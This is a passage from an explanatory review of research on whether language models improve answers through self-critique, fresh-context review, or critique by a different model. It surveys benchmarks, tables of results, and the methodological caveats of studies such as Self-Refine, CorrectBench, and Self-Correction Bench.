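The tie holds only for ideal readers, though, and no language model is one. The number 10,403 determines its prime factors, so a note saying that they are 101 and 103 adds no information, but it still helps anyone who can't factor the number quickly. Most mathematics problems likewise determine their own answers, so an ideal reader would need neither a critique nor a draft. The theorem is about information, not the work of extracting it, which is where language models go wrong. Its proof also assumes that the reader can imitate any critic, including one with different weights. A small model can't imitate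 a much larger one, so the guarantee hardly applies when the critic is the stronger model.

Tran and Kiela address part of this themselves. If a model uses a long or noisy context poorly, it in effect has a degraded version of C, and a message computed from the full C may contain more information about the answer than that degraded version. When they corrupted the input text, the single agent stayed ahead at low levels, but a chain of agents overtook it when 70% of the words or word fragments were masked or replaced at random. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the chain ahead.

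The theorem also doesn't cover a critic that uses information from outside C, and Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their study. A critique based on search results can be informative even to an ideal reader. Running a self-contained program is an in-between case, because an ideal reader could work out the output from the code, but a language model that tries to do so often gets it wrong. In both cases, a single agent could use the same tools.

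Repeated approval by the same model is weaker evidence than it looks. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model whose errors have a common hidden cause. If a model misunderstands a legal term, for example, it may write a wrong answer and then approve it ten times for the same reason. The data processing inequality limits the information the ten approvals can provide about the answer to what the shared cause contains. A critic with different weights may understand the term, but that possible benefit depends on how much the two models' errors overlap, which the inequality doesn't address.

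### Long contexts and handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) examines proofs that seem to contradict each other. Tran and Kiela's argument favours one agent, as does a related theorem by Ao and colleagues for systems that receive no new signals from outside. But Tang and colleagues proved that the relative advantage of multiple agents grows without limit as tasks get longer. Anchan and Sen trace the conflict to what each proof leaves out. Tang and colleagues give their multi-agent system several attempts at every step and don't count the extra computation, while the proofs in favour of one agent assume that its accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills up.

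Their own model treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent's context grows with every step, and the chance of an error grows with it. A fresh agent has a short context, but it depends on a summary that may omit something it needs. Anchan and Sen call the cost of the longer context the attention tax and the cost of the incomplete summary the handoff tax. They measure both as changes in −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that a step fails. For small p this is nearly the same as p, and it lets them add up losses along the chain. If a new agent takes over at every step, splitting an n-step task pays when

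```
attention tax at steps 2 to n, added up > (n − 1) × handoff tax
```

Their running example is a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context and each summary takes up 300. They assume that every token adds 0.000005 to the loss per step and that each handoff adds 0.02. The attention tax at step t is then 0.000005 × (400 × (t − 1) − 300), and its average over steps 2 to n is 0.001n − 0.0015. This exceeds 0.02 once n is above 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better from 22 on. On a long ledger, however, it is best to hand over every four or five transactions rather than after each one. If longer contexts caused no extra errors, the attention tax would be zero and every handoff would increase the loss, which agrees with Tran and Kiela.

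Anchan and Sen tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, on ledgers in which some transactions referred back to amounts from up to 12 steps earlier. A single agent got the final balance right on 49% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 4% of those with 50 and none of those with 100. A chain of agents that each handled five transactions got 64%, 18% and 10% right. On a related measure that ignored percentage fees, the theory predicted both systems' success rates to within nine points. It also predicted a crossover at 10 transactions, but the experiment didn't show one because the shortest ledger tested had 20. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after completing all the runs, and their data are compatible with a handoff tax of zero.

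A long context can make a model less reliable at following instructions without making it much worse at arithmetic. In a pilot with the same language model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong results stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was far back in the context.

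In this theory, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes is the same system as a chain of agents. Anchan and Sen therefore attribute the gain to the context reset and call the second agent "incidental". By the same reasoning, a fresh-context review should help most after a long working session. There is hardly any attention tax to avoid with the six-line function in the earlier example.

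Anchan and Sen also expect a verifier with a fresh context to share fewer causes of error with the generator, but they haven't tested this. Suppose a verifier misses every error whose cause it shares with the generator and catches 80% of the rest. If it shares the cause of half the errors, it catches 40% of them all, and if it shares the cause of only a fifth, it catches 64%. If half of all retries succeed, this improvement raises CS from 0.20 to 0.32. Their theory also assumes that the verifier never turns a right answer wrong, which makes CL equal to 1, as with an oracle. Without that assumption, a generator with 95% accuracy gains nothing overall from the loop if it spoils about 1.1% of right answers at the lower CS, or 1.7% at the higher one.

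## Experiments in which one model revises its own work

In a 2023 paper, self-critique raised GPT-4's score from 25.4 to 74.6 on conversations, where a judge picked the better of two replies. In another paper from that year, it lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Later experiments have tried to establish which result is more typical, and the answer depends heavily on the task and on how good the first draft was.

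### How Self-Refine measured its gains

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of feedback and revision. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score measures | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Judge's preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judge's preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
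| Inventing acronyms | Judge's preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required words | Share of the words used | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference scores are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-4, serving as the judge, preferred the draft or the revision. They don't measure how much better the revision was, so a revision that was slightly better every time would win by 100 to 0. The two scores add up to 100 for dialogue but only 40 for sentiment reversal, which suggests that GPT-4 had no preference in the other 60% of sentiment reversal cases.

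GPT-4 was therefore judging its own work. As a check, Madaan and colleagues compared 150 pairs of outputs per task without knowing which was the draft and which the revision. In dialogue, they preferred the revision in 47.6% of cases and the draft in 19.7%, and liked both equally in the rest. This supports the direction of GPT-4's verdict, although independent judges would have been better than the researchers themselves.

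A harder problem is that the critic and the judge could use the same criteria. For acronyms, the feedback scored pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation, and the judge's instructions listed the same four. If the drafting prompt leaves such criteria out, the revision can win simply because the feedback gave the model those criteria.

In mathematics, where scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, the gains were close to zero. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the problems both before and after revision, but 68.9% when it revised only the answers an oracle had identified as wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions from mathematics and code optimisation. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified the error's location, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model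 misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

Specific feedback helped on some tasks. ChatGPT's score for sentiment reversal was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it revised without feedback. For code optimisation, the three scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

### Why right answers turned wrong

Huang and colleagues chose three tests on which earlier papers had reported gains: GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They tested GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and the other models on 200 questions from each. For HotpotQA, they used 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before revision, after one round and after two.

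| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 | 26 → 25 → 25 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 | 49 → 49 → 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 | not tested |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 first answered correctly that he spends $75 in 30 days. When then prompted to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," it reported a mistake in the calculation and gave a wrong total.

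The default prompt is close to an instruction to find a mistake, so Huang and colleagues also tested more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. When the prompt asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K, or one question in 200. Llama 2 lost 4 points in the first round, compared with 18.5 under the default prompt. The wording therefore explains part of the drop, but none of the three prompts raised either model's score on either test.

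Performance fell most on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options tend to look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them.

This damage is hidden when an oracle that knows the correct answer decides when the model should stop revising. With an oracle, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, compared with 41.8% after self-critique without one. But each question has only five options, so under the same stopping rule, picking at random among the options not yet tried would have raised the initial score of 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. RCI, a 2023 method that prompts a model to criticise and improve its answer, had earlier gained about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, and Huang and colleagues traced those gains to this stopping rule.

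### The first draft has to be a fair one

Self-Refine's gain on a task that required text to include given words had a different cause. Its drafting prompt didn't clearly ask for all the words, while its feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task on GPT-3.5 with the original prompts, Self-Refine used seven model calls and raised coverage of the required words from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added an instruction to the drafting prompt to include all the words, a single call reached 81.8%, and revising that draft with Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1%.

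Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found similar problems throughout. Some of Self-Refine's drafting prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels, while its revision prompts had the correct labels. Studies of harmful replies often compared a revision with a draft whose prompt didn't ask for a harmless reply. Kamoi and colleagues consider a test fair if the first draft is the best the model can produce with the information available to the critic.

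By that standard, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-critique to work, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. Their conclusion concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't prove that self-critique must fail. Most of the experiments had used simple feedback prompts, which they thought could be improved.

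### Newer benchmarks, mixed results

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, applies several methods to about 100 questions from each of seven tests. The table shows the average change across several models for methods that use no outside tools. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model writes and answers questions that check its draft.

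| Test | Average first score | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −11.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 | −16.1 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 18.6 | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −18.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 |
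| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | −5.3 | +4.3 | not tested | not tested |

Reflexion gained 2.3 to 8.3 points on each of its six tests once it had tools. Weaker models tended to get stuck on wrong answers without tools.

The very large gains on GPQA are probably the least trustworthy. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the average first score was 18.6%. Some other first scores also look too low. On MATH, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini initially solved 68.0% of the problems, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 74.4%. The initial prompts or the scoring may have lowered the first scores for reasons that had little to do with the models' reasoning, and a second pass could then raise the scores without correcting a real mistake.

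Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply CoVe to separate sets of right and wrong answers. On HotpotQA, it fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Because 88.3% of Claude's own first answers on HotpotQA were already right, a round of CoVe at those rates would fix 6.1 answers in every 100 and spoil 5.9. The same kind of calculation gives almost no gain on AQUA and a gain of about 19 points on GPQA. These are rough estimates, because the answers under review came from several models and Claude might treat its own differently.

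Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, also found that self-revision can lower scores, including those of reasoning models. They tested models on two sets of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, word sorting, chess positions with a checkmate in one move, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. One round of Self-Refine lowered o3-mini's average score from 73% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%. GPT-4o gained 2 points and GPT-4o mini lost 5. A method that turns the task into a checklist lowered o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero, a drop so complete that it looks more like a formatting failure than bad reasoning.

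Wan and colleagues propose asking the model to study the task instead of criticising the answer. In their method, Self-Thought, the model writes a template listing the problem's variables, constraints and general type, then solves the problem again using the template and its old answer. Average scores rose from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, 34% to 51% for GPT-4o, 73% to 78% for o3-mini and 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. In a test on the AIME problems, giving the template instructions at the start worked less well than the full procedure, which suggests that the instructions alone don't fully explain the gains. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

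In a variant for smaller models, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 28% to 62% when it received a template from GPT-4o mini. This goes beyond self-revision because the template came from another model, and the experimenters had picked it from cases where it led to the right answer.

### How much of the gain comes from the critique

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, came closest to isolating the effect of the critique. Their procedure samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem and takes each through four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. The eight final answers then go to a vote. The procedure uses 104 calls, compared with eight for an ordinary vote. They then removed the critique and kept everything else.

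With two Qwen models and five tests, the version with the critique scored higher than the version without it in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other. Most of the differences were small. On 500 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with an ordinary vote, 55.6% with rewriting but no critique, and 58.0% with both. Rewriting added 26.2 points and the critique another 2.4. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewriting added 1.4 points and the critique 1.2. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique supplies useful feedback and doesn't merely add computation, but their experiment can't separate the two effects, because removing the critique also removes a third of the calls in each round.

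Their counts of answer changes show that, for some models and rounds, correction turned more individual solutions from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The final vote could still improve, since one wrong solution does little harm if the other seven don't make the same mistake. An improvement in this system therefore doesn't imply that a single critique and revision would help.

Bad criticism can also go unnoticed when only the final answer is checked. Bilal and colleagues present one geometry solution as a success for the critic. The answer was 28° both before and after the critique, so an accuracy score counts both versions as correct. But the critique proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle −34°. The model ignored that equation and rebuilt its proof, introducing a different error. Sides AB and BC are equal, so the equal angles are at A and C, but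 the new proof puts them at B and C.

The experiment removes the critic but never replaces it with another one, a limitation shared by all tests of pure self-critique. When a model misses an error in its own draft, it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may overlook something it would catch in someone else's draft. Both lead to the same score, so a failure of self-critique is not evidence that a second agent would succeed. A second agent may also still be needed when self-critique succeeds.

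### Which tasks gain

The clearest gains came when Stav and colleagues gave five models logical formulas to solve, a task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. One review raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems, and Haiku and Gemini never did. A model can check that every clause of the formula holds, which gives it a definite reason to keep a good answer.

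Expert-level multiple-choice questions offer no such check. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku first answered 11.0% of the questions correctly. In revision, it changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers to right ones on 11%, finishing at 13.5%. Since it abandoned three quarters of its right answers, it was hardly identifying its mistakes, and the small net gain may be due in good part to luck.

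Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. Two other models rated how much reasoning each task required and how easy its answers were to check. Both ratings correlated with the average gain (0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for checking). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points and time arithmetic gained 12.7, while film recommendations lost 4.3. Recognising geometric shapes lost 2.1 points even though it was rated 90 out of 100 for reasoning.

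A weak first draft leaves more to fix, provided the model is able to fix it. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points on the collection's open-ended questions, from 80.9%, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained 11.7, from 35.3%. But Mistral Large had almost no success in the word-guessing game Wordle, and reviewing its guesses didn't lead it to change any. Strong reasoning models may also do much of the checking before giving their first answer. That would fit the small effects for Gemini 3 Pro and the mixed results that Liu and Meng found for o3-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.

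Some errors are easier to spot than to avoid. A writer who must use 30 given words can easily leave one out, and a reader can find the omission by checking each word on the list. This helps only if the model actually carries out the check. In the Game of 24, checking an answer takes a line of arithmetic, and Kamoi and colleagues named it as a task where self-correction should work. But when Wan and colleagues ran Self-Refine on it, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because revision corrected 5.1% of all answers and made 37.8% wrong that had been right. The prompts may partly explain why the results on logical formulas were different, since Stav and colleagues told the model to check every clause one by one.

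## Experiments that change who does the critique

When a model fails to find its own mistake, the failure alone doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistake or overlooked it. The remedy for missing knowledge is a critic with different weights or with tools. If the model overlooked the mistake, it may do better when the draft no longer looks like its own, or when it can't see the conversation that produced the draft. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing who appears to have made the error, what the critic has read and which model acts as the critic.

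### Whose error it appears to be

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same mistake either in their own reply or in the user's message. The wording stays the same, and only the marker showing who wrote it moves. In Tsui's example, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the model's reply already contains the sentence "The answer is 3." The model could continue, but it ends its turn. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies that the answer is 2.

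The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui measures how often a model still reaches the right answer in each version:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply
                  / accuracy with the error in the user's message)
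```

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of arithmetic errors when they were in the user's message, but from only 1.9% of the same errors when they were in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model.

Most of the gap disappeared when Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error. These are the average percentages of right final answers:

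| Test | Error in the model's reply | Same error, then "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School arithmetic | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could fix many of these errors without a second agent. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That risk is real, since the similar prompt "Are you sure?" lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

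Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the median example contains no correcting words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

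The marker also affects the model's internal activations. Tsui compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in the two versions and shifted them from the "own reply" state towards the "user's message" state. This raised recovery on school arithmetic from 1.9% to as much as 31.4% with no change to the text. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

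There are two reasons not to read 64.5% as the share of mistakes that a separate critic would catch. First, nobody asks for a review in the own-reply version, whereas a critique loop always includes such a request, usually in a new turn. Tsui can't separate the effect of the author's role from the effect of starting a new turn, so ordinary self-critique may already avoid part of the blind spot. Second, the models corrected far fewer real mistakes. Tsui took errors that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to fix many of the others.

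### What the critic has read

A model that reviews a draft in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of review with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude also planted five errors in each piece. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. Claude then reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions.

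Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| What the reviewer had read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session: only the finished work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session: the whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session: the original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
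| Same session, second review: the conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song has since withdrawn most of that claim because the result came from the first run. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2 in that run, then 25.0 and 23.7 in the next two. A single review in the same session did better in the second run, and the reviewer that saw the request did better in the third.

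After an audit of the records, Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not be model output. The run's F1 was only 19.4, and including it would make the fresh session significantly better than every alternative. Without it, only the fresh session's advantage over a second same-session review is robust (p = 0.004). The p-values are 0.057 for the comparison with the reviewer that saw the request and 0.26 for the comparison with the single same-session review.

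Even the surviving result has other possible explanations. The reviewers in fresh sessions wrote in English, while those in the original session wrote in Korean. Reviewing in English may have helped Claude, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean keywords and may have missed valid findings written in English. The program also counted a correct report of an unplanned bug as a false alarm. Song has no raw model output for the remaining runs and calls them unverified.

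If someone wants a second review, a new session is probably better for it than the original one, where the model can read its earlier findings and seems to add more noise. The experiment doesn't establish that a review in a new session beats a single review in the original one. It may also have been a poor test of the idea, because Claude wrote the pieces from fixed prompts and the sessions were probably short, while Anchan and Sen's theory predicts a larger benefit after long sessions.

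The low score of the reviewer that saw the request also isn't a good reason to hide the task from a critic. Most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, can be found without knowing the task. But a critic needs to know the task to tell whether a well-made piece of work is what the user asked for.

### Whose weights the critic has

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) paired models as solver and verifier in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and arithmetic to scientific knowledge. The verifier reads a question and an answer, reasons about them and marks the answer correct or incorrect. After a rejection, the solver starts again without seeing the verifier's reasons, so the process filters answers rather than revising them in response to a critique.

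Lu and colleagues measure what the filter is worth by its verifier gain:

```
verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy
```

Here precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Precision is 54/74, or 73%, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. A stricter verifier that accepts 48 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a precision of 91% and a gain of 31 points, even though it rejects more right answers. A verifier that accepts every answer judges 60 of them correctly but has a gain of zero.

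The formula assumes unlimited retries and treats every retry as a new chance of success. If the solver always fails on the same 40 of 100 questions, no verifier can raise its score above 60%, so the predicted gain is an upper bound. The formula still predicted the measured improvement well in a check on 144 pairs of smaller models, with at most ten attempts per question.

The main comparison covered 21 models with post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Verifier gain was smallest when a model verified its own answers, somewhat larger when it verified models from the same family, and largest when it verified models from other families. The difference came from verifiers accepting wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly less likely to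 accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions resembled their own.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't always mean that a model really checked its work, but the result fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models rarely leave a fixable error uncorrected in their own text.

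Part of the advantage of using a judge from a different family may come from the judge's greater ability rather than the difference in family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best solvers, so when they judged other families, they often judged weaker models that had more wrong answers to filter out. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

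### Self-preference and shared errors

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings, also found that most critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models. These included some of the strongest critics, although two models judged their own more accurately.

Replacing the critic helps only if the new one makes different mistakes, and models from different developers often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models agree on wrong answers more often than weak ones do. On one leaderboard, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the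 time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the rest. Even a critic from another company can approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

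In a follow-up to the fresh-session experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 pieces of work. Given only the finished work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1, not significantly different from Claude's 28.6 in a fresh session. The lighter Gemini model scored 27.0. But GPT-5.4 and Claude found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

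That comparison suggests a benefit from mixing models, but the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the mix. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The headline figure also uses Claude's best run. In its other two fresh-session runs, Claude found only 37 and 29 errors.

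The type of work also seemed to matter. On the tutorials, all six setups with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 of any condition. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

### Whether the final answer improves

Song counts the errors a reviewer finds, and Lu and colleagues count accept-or-reject decisions. Several experiments from 2026 instead measure what happens when a model uses a critique to rewrite an answer.

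Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, varied the reviewer while keeping the generator and its first drafts the same. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. A reviewer then saw the problem and the end of the solution. If it rejected the solution, the generator revised once using the critique.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Fixed | Spoiled | Final score |
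|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer caught more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones. This is the opposite of self-preference, so a model's bias towards its own work evidently depends on the model and the prompt. The false rejections did little damage because the generator kept its answer after 15 of the 18. Both rates in Yang and colleagues' recurrence were better with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, at 1.00 rather than 0.94 for CL and 0.25 rather than 0.19 for CS.

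Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer was statistically significant. Its final score did not differ significantly from the same-model reviewer's (p = 0.238), and 100 problems are too few to show whether the difference is real. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b can solve alone. If it can solve many more than 52, its critiques may mainly have supplied its own solutions.

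*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included that missing baseline for two strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and wrote the final program itself. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests and how many programs the reviewer fixed and broke.

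| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it by 12.9, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model. No combination did better than Claude writing alone. Claude's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, since only ten had failed at the start, leaving few to fix and 106 that could be broken. In selected examples, Xiang and colleagues noticed that harmful reviews tended to replace a working program with a new design, while helpful ones repaired a single flaw, but they didn't count how often this happened.

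A much larger experiment showed the same pattern. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, with each model reviewing the other's answers. When the stronger model reviewed, the final answers were significantly better than the weaker model's own answers in 42 of the 48 pairs, but better than the stronger model's own in only one. When the weaker model reviewed, the final answers were better than the stronger model's own in eight pairs and worse in 22.

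Llama 3.1 8B's score in mathematics rose by 33.2 points when Qwen3-8B reviewed its answers, but Qwen3-8B scored 6.4 points higher still when it answered the questions itself. The usual comparison, with Llama's original score alone, can therefore mislead. Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of improvement "capability transfer", because the reviewer supplies answers it could have given alone. They use "verification" only for a gain over both models.

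The reviewers fell short because they followed the answer they were reviewing. One problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama's list of primes stopped at 29, and it answered 10. Qwen3-8B found all 11 when working alone. As a reviewer, it wrote the correct limit of 31.62 for the primes, then reproduced Llama's list and answered 10.

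Reviewers often lost correct answers after seeing the generator's draft. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the reviewer answered correctly alone and the generator got wrong. After the review, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as reviewer and 17% with the weaker one. A control with mathematics problems showed that the loss came from seeing the generator's solution rather than from reviewing itself. Reviewers kept 467 of 468 such correct answers when they saw their own earlier solution, but only 306 when they saw the generator's. Telling the reviewer to solve the problem before considering the draft didn't help, since the draft was already in its context.

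This result and Tsui's finding that models corrected many errors once they came from someone else can both be true. A model may recover from more errors in a user's message than in its own reply, and still do worse than if it had never seen the error. A fresh context removes the reasoning behind a draft, but the draft can still bias the critic towards the same mistake.

Reasoning before the review reduced this effect but did not remove it. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of its right answers when it reviewed the weaker Llama model, up from 77%. It still lost 21 of 64 right answers when it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, and in both cases the final score was about three points below Qwen3-8B's own score. Zhang and Shrestha ran this check on only 500 mathematics problems, and none of their models had more than 72 billion parameters, so stronger reasoning models may be better at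 resisting a wrong draft.

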